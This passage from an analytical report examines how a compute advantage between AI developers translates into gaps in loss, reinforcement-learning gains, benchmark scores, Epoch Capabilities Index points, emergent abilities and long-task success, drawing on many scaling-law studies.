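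The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the transformer's curve is steeper, its advantage grows as the models improve. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer at a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much at a reducible loss of 2.5. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the factor reaches the hundreds. Reversing four later improvements to the transformer lowered its exponent only slightly, to 0.089.

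If a leader and a follower both switch from the LSTM to the transformer, the leader gains more. One way to see this is to convert each side's transformer compute into the LSTM compute that would give the same loss. A ratio of *r* then becomes *r*^(0.093/0.067), or about *r*^1.39:

| Ratio in raw compute | Ratio in LSTM-equivalent compute |
|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 3.5 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 |
| 10 to 1 | 24 to 1 |

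Sharing a method of this kind would therefore help the follower in absolute terms but widen the gap. The leader may also be the first to find such methods, since they can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small experiments. A developer that can't run large tests might discard a method as important as the transformer after a disappointing small trial.

This argument rests mostly on two changes, the switch to transformers and the switch to Hoffmann's rule, which together make up 88% of the efficiency gains that the study reconstructs up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. But the estimate for the transformer extrapolates from models trained with a tiny fraction of the compute in question. The study puts the total gain at 3,360 times. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere between 485 and 35,860 times,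 even with the curves still matching the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. Some of that difference may exist only because nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers. Scale-dependent gains probably favour the leader, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and most ordinary improvements seem to help both sides in the same proportion.

### Reinforcement learning

Everything so far concerns *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts problems and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. At first, RL used little of the compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) on RL for its model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of what it had used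 for pretraining. OpenAI then increased its RL compute more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3.

Khatri and colleagues measured the share of mathematics problems that a model solved on problems held back from training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*R*max − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*b*).

*R*₀ is the success rate before RL, *R*max is the ceiling, *C*mid is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and *b* sets the steepness. For a model with 8 billion weights, their best recipe had a ceiling of 61%, plus or minus two points. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000, and the results stayed close to the prediction.

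On this curve, the leader's advantage depends on the absolute amounts of compute as well as their ratio. Suppose the steepness is 2, close to the value found for that recipe, and the leader has ten times the follower's compute. If the follower has a tenth of *C*mid, it gets 1% of the possible gain and the leader gets 50%. If the follower has *C*mid, it gets 50% and the leader gets 99%. If the follower has ten times *C*mid, it already gets 99%, so the leader's extra compute adds almost nothing on those problems. This is partly because the measure is a success rate, which can't exceed 100%.

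The ceiling depends on methods as well as compute. In one comparison, calculating one layer of the network with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A leader that missed this fix would fall behind a follower that adopted it once both had used enough compute, and more RL with the same recipe wouldn't close the gap. Larger models also have higher ceilings, and one larger model overtook the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute.

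Other researchers have fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as Altman's rule would suggest. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried both a straight line and an S-curve on a model with 14 billion weights. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the range used for fitting, so the researchers kept training until they had used almost twice as much compute. The version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off and mostly followed the S-curve. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. A straight line in a short RL run is therefore weak evidence that the gains will continue.

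The clearest logarithmic relationship between compute and capability comes from computer games. At Google DeepMind, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two games for *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* and rated them in Elo points, the system used for chess players. They compared each pair of agents on the same set of game levels and counted the higher score as a win. A tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points in one game and 224 in the other, which corresponds to beating the agent with less compute roughly 80% and 78% of the time. An agent with twice the compute of its opponent would win about 60% of the time in both games, and one with 3.5 times the compute would win about 68% and 67% of the time.

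Elo is itself a logarithmic scale with no ceiling, and the average game score didn't fit a logarithm nearly as well. Even the line fitted to Elo predicted ratings 80 points too high in both games when the researchers used a hundred times the compute of the largest run in the fit. These agents are also far smaller than language models and learn nothing from text, so the result shows that logarithmic returns can occur in RL but doesn't show that the leading labs get them.

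RL may also improve a model only in the subjects it trains on. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training (2025)* found that training on mathematics improved mathematical reasoning but had a negligible effect on other kinds of tasks. Cheng and colleagues found gains on some unrelated tasks and losses on others, depending on the model. If the gains don't transfer, a leader with more compute for RL would have to spread it over many subjects to stay ahead in all of them.

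The gain from RL depends on pretraining, though. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human chess games. They then used RL on chess puzzles to train models with 36 combinations of size and pretraining. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL, and this correlation strengthened with more RL. Each tenfold increase in RL compute also raised the success rate more for models that had seen more games. A test with a 1-billion-weight model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

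These models are small, and the straight-line fits hold only before the success rate levels off. But if the pattern extends to larger models, a leader that spends its extra compute on pretraining starts RL from a higher level and gains more from each further doubling. A modest gap in pretraining loss could then become a wider gap in the finished models' capabilities.

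## From loss to test scores and capability indices

Most people outside the labs judge models by the percentage of questions they get right on *benchmarks*, which are standard tests with fixed questions, rather than by loss gaps of a few hundredths. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual way to predict this percentage: fit loss to compute, then fit the test score to the loss with an S-shaped curve. The second step is important for comparing rivals because the same gap in loss can become a large or a tiny gap in test scores.

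### Why scores follow an S-curve

Suppose a test has a few very easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. A weak model answers only the easy ones, and a little more ability raises its score very little, because few questions are only slightly too hard for it. Once it reaches the medium questions, the same amount of extra ability brings many more correct answers. Near the top, only the hardest questions remain, and the score flattens again. If ability grows with the logarithm of compute, a plot of the score against log compute is S-shaped.

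Researchers straighten this curve with *log-odds*. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 50% has odds of 1 and a score of 90% has odds of 9. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, and they have no ceiling. If the S-curve has the standard *logistic* form, then

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(*C*),

where *y* is the score and *C* the training compute. Every tenfold increase in compute adds *b* to the log-odds, whatever the starting score. This is Altman's rule, with log-odds as the measure of intelligence.

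A model that picks answers at random on a four-choice test scores about 25%. To correct for this, researchers subtract the score expected from guessing and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 100%, so a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%.

Instead of the logistic curve, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) used −ln *y* = *A* / *C*^*α*, which also gives an S-shaped curve, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error across twelve tests was two percentage points. They found this more accurate than predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss, because the two-step method adds the errors of both steps. *Universal scaling law*, by Bu, Han and colleagues at Meta (2026), extended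 such predictions to every point in a training run, rather than only the end, for both loss and test scores.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that test performance closely followed a straight line, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. The S-curve is therefore a better guide to broad tests and averages than to any particular task.

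### What 809 models show

For an estimate of *b* from models that people actually use, the best source is Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They gathered 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Their equation is

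ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* · log₁₀(*C*) + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*.

The term *δ* depends on the period of the model's release and captures methods that the whole field shares. The term *ν* depends on the developer and is the "secret sauce" of the title. The term *ε* is whatever remains for an individual model. The estimate of *β* is 0.79, with a standard error of 0.19, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2.

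By the same equation, a methods advantage of *δ* in log-odds has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(*δ*/*β*). By this measure, shared progress between the first period and the last was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used its compute 60 times as efficiently as they did.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The exact share depends on the starting point chosen for compute, so it is easier to compare two models. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, scored 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times the compute, which alone accounts for a rise of 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the companies 0.3, but GPT-4.5 fell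 1.3 short of what its compute and its maker would predict.

Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Even among one developer's models, after allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. At equal compute, their scores would differ by 1.3 in log-odds, considerably more than the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

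The two findings are consistent because the frontier result concerns a 5,000-fold increase over two years, which is far larger than the 41-fold scatter, whereas a compute ratio of 2 or even 10 between rivals is smaller than the scatter. Suppose that two developers have equally good methods on average, that each releases one model, and that the scatter follows a bell curve. A developer with twice the compute of its rival then has the better model 63% of the time, rising to 73% with 3.5 times the compute and 87% with ten times. Real developers try many variants and release the good ones, so luck probably matters less than in this calculation. Even so, Mertens and colleagues somewhat overstate the case when they conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute. Their evidence supports this for very large ratios, but at 2 to 1 a difference in methods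 could easily decide who is ahead.

Their data have several other limits:

- The main result rests on one test, although a repeat with the mathematics test MATH Level 5 gave a similar picture with even more scatter (186-fold).
- The sample ends in March 2025 and leaves out *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, because nobody had data on the compute they use to do so.
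- Many entries are adapted versions of the same model. Just 211 base models lie behind 770 entries on the main leaderboard.
- The compute of the largest closed models comes from uncertain outside estimates. Without them, DeepSeek-V3 becomes the best model, and compute accounts for 1.5 of a rise of about 1.8 in log-odds.

*β* may also be lower for larger models, where it matters most. Among the ten major developers, it was 1.10 for the smaller half of their models and 0.47 for the larger half. Returns in log-odds may shrink at large scale, or 61 models may be too few to tell. When Mertens and colleagues allowed *β* to change over time, they found no significant change.

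### The three ratios on a test

With *β* = 0.79, a leader that uses the same methods as the follower gets these scores:

| Follower's score | Leader at 2 to 1 | Leader at 3.5 to 1 | Leader at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3% | 7.5% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 56% | 61% | 69% |
| 90% | 91.9% | 93.3% | 95.2% |

Ten times the compute adds 19 percentage points in the middle of the scale and about 5 at either end. With the lower *β* of 0.47, the middle row becomes 54%, 56% and 61%.

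A five-point lead can still mean a lot. Near the bottom of the scale, the leader's model solves twice as many problems as the follower's. Near the top, it makes half as many mistakes, which may matter more than the score suggests if a job has many steps and one mistake ruins it.

The bottom row also shows how percentage scores can make a constant lead seem to almost disappear. Suppose the leader always has ten times the follower's compute as both grow. On a fixed test, the leader is 19 points ahead when the follower scores 50%, 5 points ahead when it scores 90%, and 1 point ahead when it scores 98%. In log-odds, the lead is 0.79 throughout.

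The row for 5% is the least certain. If Krajewski's *α* is chosen to make his curve as steep as the logistic curve at 50%, ten times the compute raises a score of 5% to 18%, compared with 10% on the logistic curve. From a starting score of 90%, the two formulas differ by only one percentage point. The effect of extra compute is therefore especially hard to predict for tasks that models can barely do yet.

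Test scores rise by a steady number of percentage points per tenfold increase in compute only in the middle of the curve. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that ten times the compute added around 12 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and around 17 on MATH Level 5. On GPQA Diamond, this applied only above 10^24 FLOP, because most models trained with less scored little better than chance. The pattern must also break down near the top of the scale, since a model that scores 90% cannot gain another 12 points.

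### How Epoch AI joins many tests into one scale

Individual tests tend to stop being useful within one to three years, Epoch AI finds, so its Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, which starts from the same logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*M* − *D*))).

*M* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *s* is its steepness. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Steep tests separate similar models well, but only over a narrow range of capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests with the same difficulty, ARC-AGI and WeirdML. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

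Nobody can observe *M*, *D* or *s* directly, so a program adjusts them together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Most models had taken only some of the tests, but the program can use models that took both an old test and a new one to estimate how much harder the new one is. It can then compare two models that have no test in common. The current index covers 41 tests, by Epoch AI's count, and has no maximum. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

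Compute plays no part in this calculation, so any relationship between the index and compute is a genuine finding. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with log compute:

*M* = *b* + *k* · ln(*C*).

To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, *k* was estimated within families of models that Meta had trained with the same recipe. It was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, averaging 0.168. Across all models it was 0.22, which is probably too high because newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods.

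These values use the paper's original units. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 0.84 units apart there and are 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 points. That gives a rough conversion for the worked example:

| Compute ratio | Leader's advantage in ECI points | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 3 | 2 to 5 |
| 3.5 to 1 | 5 | 4 to 8 |
| 10 to 1 | 9 | 7 to 15 |

The low end of the range uses the *k* of Llama 3.1. The high end comes from newer index values for Llama 2. Meta trained the versions with 7 and 70 billion weights on the same amount of text, so the larger one took ten times as much compute. They scored 98.4 and 113.6 in Epoch AI's data from September 2026.

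On this scale, returns to compute are logarithmic. Each doubling adds about the same number of points whether a model starts at 100 or 150, while the steps in loss shrink and the steps in percent correct grow and then shrink. The steady gain in points is partly due to the index's logistic curve, which measures ability in log-odds, and log-odds rise steadily with log compute. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line capped at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well, so the data don't prove that a point means exactly the same thing everywhere on the scale.

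The estimate of *k* is less certain than the shape of the curve. It is based on three families of four models each, all from Meta and none of them reasoning models. Ho and colleagues distrust the low value for Llama 3.1 but could not explain it. The low value may reflect a real weakening of returns at scale, since the larger models in the MMLU-Pro data also benefited less from compute.

A lead of 3 points, the central estimate for a doubling, is also hard to detect, because the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone runs from 159 to 166. Developers can gain about as much by preparing for particular tests. Ho and colleagues estimated capability to be about 3 points higher on tests for which the big labs publish their results than on tests for which they don't, although this difference could be chance. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can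 download, tune them more aggressively to the tests. If so, the index understates how far these models, which include the best Chinese ones, trail closed models.

A single number also doesn't show what a model is good at. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on a programming test, and lower on a test with images, than their overall capability predicted. Two models with the same ECI can therefore differ a lot in a contest that depends on one skill.

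### Whether a flat curve means a wall

Some people see the flattening of test scores as proof that extra compute no longer helps. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) fitted an S-curve to the MMLU-Pro scores of two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. The curve levels off near 95%. On it, ten times the compute adds about 12 points at 10^25 FLOP, 3 points at 10^26 and less than one point beyond 10^27. Shukla treats a score of 90% as a stand-in for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason and learn like a human, and concludes that "scale alone is no longer the path to AGI".

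But scores on any test with a ceiling have to flatten, even if the returns to compute never weaken. With the *β* of 0.79, three tenfold increases in compute take a model from 90% to 95.2%, then 97.8%, then 99.0%. The gains shrink from 5 points to 1, though each increase adds the same amount to the log-odds. A flat curve near the top of MMLU-Pro therefore can't show whether progress has stalled or continued steadily.

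The curve is also weak evidence, because many different S-curves pass through two points. Shukla also uses Hoffmann's exponent for model size, 0.34, where the much smaller exponent for compute belongs. The larger number makes the loss approach its floor too soon. The limit near 95% could easily come from the test, since even a perfect model will score below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong.

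*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation. A test is *saturated* when nobody can reliably tell the top models apart and their scores are close to the highest the test allows. *Stagnation* is when the top models are indistinguishable but still have room to improve. If AI capability had reached a real limit, hard tests should show stagnation, and there is little sign of that. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test that its makers designed to be hard for AI.

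ECI scores have not levelled off either. The best model scored 155 in December 2025, shortly after Shukla's essay, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. By November the record was 174, the score *The Epoch Brief* gives for Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models gained 6 a year.

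That difference is consistent with a weaker version of the argument, that ever larger pretraining runs alone bring disappointing gains. GPT-4.5, an enormous model without reasoning, scored 138 in February 2025, below the 143 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored two months earlier. GPT-5 then scored 150 with less training compute than GPT-4.5. Shukla did expect progress from better post-training and from letting models think for longer, and much of the progress came from these. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year with no increase in training compute, over half of the total rise of 0.55. Their estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so compute could account for anything from very little to most of the recent gains.

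## Abilities that appear suddenly, and tasks with many steps

With the same methods, a leader with ten times the follower's compute trains a model that scores about nine points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index and has 30% less reducible loss. Even gains this smooth might still let the leader's model do things the follower's can't, if some abilities appear only below a certain loss, or if a task has so many steps that a slightly lower error rate determines whether a model finishes it.

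### The first reports of jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects dozens of examples from published results. In a typical case, researchers gave each model a few solved problems followed by a new one. Smaller models spanning several orders of magnitude of training compute scored no better than guessing, while a larger one did far better.

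| Task | Training compute at which the ability appeared (FLOP) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10^22 | GPT-3, 13 billion weights |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | 5.0 × 10^23 | Gopher, 280 billion |
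| Word in Context, telling apart the senses of a word | 2.5 × 10^24 | PaLM, 540 billion |

GPT-3 failed Word in Context, the task in the last row, even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later passed with the same kind of design and objective, using about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3. GPT-3's failure was therefore poor evidence about whether a model trained with more compute would pass.

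Some techniques also worked only in large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering beat asking for the answer directly only from about 10^23 FLOP. Training on written instructions made models of 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less worse at unfamiliar tasks and made models of 10^23 FLOP better. (Other researchers soon got the same benefit in smaller models with a different design.)

These data are too coarse to show how sharp the jumps were. The larger GPT-3 model in the table used 13 times as much compute as the smaller one, so an ability that only the larger one had could have appeared anywhere in between. A leader with 2 or 3.5 times the compute of a follower might have all of that ability, some of it or none. The compute at which an ability appears also depends on the model family. Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23 FLOP for three-digit arithmetic, roughly four times as much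 as GPT-3. A leader with LaMDA's methods and 3.5 times the compute could therefore have lacked a skill that a follower with GPT-3's methods had.

### All-or-nothing scoring

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model's loss on each token is *L*, it gives the correct token a probability of e^(−*L*). If an answer has *n* tokens and counts as correct only when all of them are right, the probability of success is about e^(−*nL*), assuming the errors are independent.

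If the answer to an addition problem has five digits, a model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 70% per digit the figure is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. The sudden rise appears only in this all-or-nothing score, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the same answers improved smoothly when scored by how many changes each needed to become correct. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. A model that gets one problem in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred problems, so it appears to lack the ability entirely.

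Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests and the source of many reported jumps. More than 92% of the jumps that researchers had labelled by hand appeared under just two of its 39 preferred scoring methods. One gives a point only if the output exactly matches the correct text, and the other only if the model gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question the highest probability. For LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks vanished under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

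Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. They thought strict scoring was an incomplete explanation, because accuracy also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. But classification scoring has a threshold too, because the correct option must be the most probable one to count. If its probability rises from 20% to 24% while another option stays at 25%, the answer is still marked wrong.

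The scoring argument is convincing for most of the early examples. It matters less for political leads than the word "mirage" suggests, because many real contests are also all-or-nothing. An attack on a computer network fails if it gets only four of its five necessary steps right. But a developer or government that tracks the error on each step may see a jump coming while the success rate is still zero.

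### Thresholds in loss

Some jumps remain under finer measures. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They gave the models twelve tests and plotted the scores against loss instead of size or compute.

Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The researchers then repeated MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct option as the score, which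 has no built-in threshold, and again found no improvement while loss was above 2.2. The Brier score improved before that point, but they argue that a better Brier score need not mean better performance on the task.

Scores climbed gradually once loss fell below the threshold, so a leader whose loss is just below it has only a weak version of the ability.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in much smaller networks that learn to recall and continue number sequences. The larger networks in the study learned each skill after fewer training examples, but networks of almost every size learned it at about the same loss.

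Loss thresholds fit easily into the worked example. The follower had a loss of 1.843 after 10^25 FLOP, and the leader had 1.828 with twice the compute, 1.818 with 3.5 times and 1.800 with ten times. If an ability appears at a loss of 1.82, a leader with twice the compute doesn't have it, while leaders with 3.5 or ten times the compute do. If it appears at 1.79, none of them has it. (The 2.2 of Du and colleagues can't be placed on this scale, because their text and tokens were different.)

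*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that, mathematically, no transformer can solve below a minimum number of layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. The result does show that real jumps are possible. But developers choose the number of layers, and frontier models have many, so the result is little help in predicting which abilities a modern follower would lack.

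### Chance differences between training runs

Two training runs with identical compute and data can produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the text are random. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they rarely see this variation. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to find out how much it matters.

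In one experiment, researchers trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each network size, they trained 200 copies that differed only in their random starting points. At many sizes, the results formed two separate groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that hadn't. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of successful copies and the average score rose gradually.

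Zhao and colleagues also reset the final layers of two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to random values. They trained 80 copies on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Copies of the smaller model split into a group near 0%, which couldn't produce an answer in the required format, and a group at 25% (chance) or above. Copies of the larger model all scored around chance or better. The smaller model's MMLU loss showed the same two groups, so strict scoring did not create them.

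On this account, each side of the earlier debate is partly right. A single model either has the ability or lacks it, but the probability of having it changes smoothly with scale. Suppose an ability appears in 30% of training runs at the follower's scale and 60% at the leader's. If each trains one model, there is a 42% chance that only the leader's model has the ability and a 12% chance that only the follower's does. Otherwise, both models have it or both lack it.

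The experiments were very different from training a frontier model, and the Qwen copies were mostly relearning how to answer multiple-choice questions. No one trains a frontier model 80 times to measure how much the results vary. Still, a developer with much more compute may not get a particular ability in a given training run, and a follower may get it by luck.

Attempts to predict jumps have had partial success. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Snell and others, in which training a model directly on an emergent task made the ability appear at a smaller scale. A developer can use this method to preview what a larger model may do. A follower can also use it to catch up, since some small models seem to be limited more by a lack of relevant training examples than by their size. Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion weights had already beaten the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on MMLU with less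 compute, because it was trained on more and better-filtered text. An estimate of the compute needed for an ability is therefore reliable only if nobody finds better data for it.

### How small errors compound

Many tasks of political interest have hundreds or thousands of steps. Suppose that a model fails at each step with probability *ε*, that the failures are independent, and that one failure ruins the task. The probability of completing *T* steps is

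(1 − *ε*)^*T* ≈ e^(−*εT*)

when *ε* is small. Setting this equal to a required success rate *q* and solving for *T* gives the longest task that the model completes at that rate:

*T* ≈ −ln(*q*) / *ε*.

With an error rate of 0.1%, the model completes tasks of about 693 steps half the time. Halving the error rate doubles the length.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that short tests hide the value of scaling. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step doubles the length of the task a model can complete, and so does going from 99.5% to 99.75%. Smaller and smaller gains in accuracy can therefore sustain exponential growth in task length.

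Whether those smaller gains justify the compute depends on how much compute they require. Fogelson and colleagues reason that, when errors are rare, the error rate is roughly proportional to the reducible loss. With the exponent of 0.155, halving the error rate takes 88 times the compute. The length of the tasks a model can complete still grows without limit, but only as *r*^0.155, so ten times the compute increases it by 43%.

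A follower with an error rate of 0.1% completes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the leader does better by these amounts:

| Number of steps | Follower | Leader at 2 to 1 | Leader at 3.5 to 1 | Leader at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 41% | 44% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 3.0% |

The 1,000-step task is close to the length at which the gap is widest. In this model, a leader with ten times the compute is never more than 13 percentage points ahead, for any task length and any small error rate. The limit is 7 points with 3.5 times the compute and 4 points with twice the compute. To raise its success rate on a task from 10% to 90%, a developer would have to cut its error rate by a factor of 22, which takes more than 400 million times the compute.

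So compounding alone does not turn any of the three ratios into a difference between being able to do a task and not being able to. But it does make rare successes more common for the leader. On the 5,000-step task, the leader with ten times the compute succeeds over four times as often as the follower, which is valuable if the leader can try repeatedly and failures have minor consequences.

### What real models do on long tasks

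Each of the model's three assumptions can fail. Sinha and colleagues tested one of them, that the error rate stays constant, with a deliberately simple task. They gave AI models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the AI model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and almost all the AI models got the first step right.

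When the models could not reason before answering, even the best of those with up to 32 billion weights fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy on each turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although Sinha and colleagues had at most four sizes per family and chose not to fit a scaling law.

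One cause was the models' own mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Larger models were no less vulnerable. But models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer stayed accurate even when the whole record was wrong.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably do even a handful without writing out intermediate steps, while its reasoning version, R1, could do more than 100. In the simple model, no difference in pretraining compute between today's rivals would have this effect. A follower that adopts such a method first could do longer tasks than a leader with ten times its compute.

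Among reasoning models, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If errors were independent, this would mean accuracies of 99.990% and 99.948% per addition. The two models would score the same on an ordinary test of single additions.

Data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests that errors are not independent. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR gives models more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve of success rate against task length.

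METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which METR normally runs six times each, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed all six times on fewer than 2% of these tasks.

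Most of these failures therefore happened because the task required something specific that the model couldn't do, rather than because of a random mistake. That makes single tasks more like the thresholds of Du and colleagues. Trying again doesn't help a follower whose model lacks a necessary skill, while a leader whose model has it may succeed every time.

### Time horizon against training compute

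There is little direct evidence on how compute affects time horizon. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use nearly the same methods, so most of the difference between them should come from compute. METR's tasks had been run only on the Llama models, and somewhat less carefully than usual. The paper estimates the other models' time horizons from ordinary test scores.

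They found that time horizon rises roughly as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.454. The relationship held reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, and a single exponent explained 91% of the variation within each family and test. The curve flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so some sizes used their compute more efficiently than others. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%, but a curve with diminishing returns still fitted slightly better.

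The exponent of 0.454 is about three times that of the simple model. The difference for the three ratios is large:

| Compute ratio | Longer time horizon, simple model | Longer time horizon, measured exponent | Success on the 1,000-step task, simple model | Success on the 1,000-step task, measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 11% | 37% | 41% | 48% |
| 3.5 to 1 | 21% | 77% | 44% | 57% |
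| 10 to 1 | 43% | 184% | 50% | 70% |

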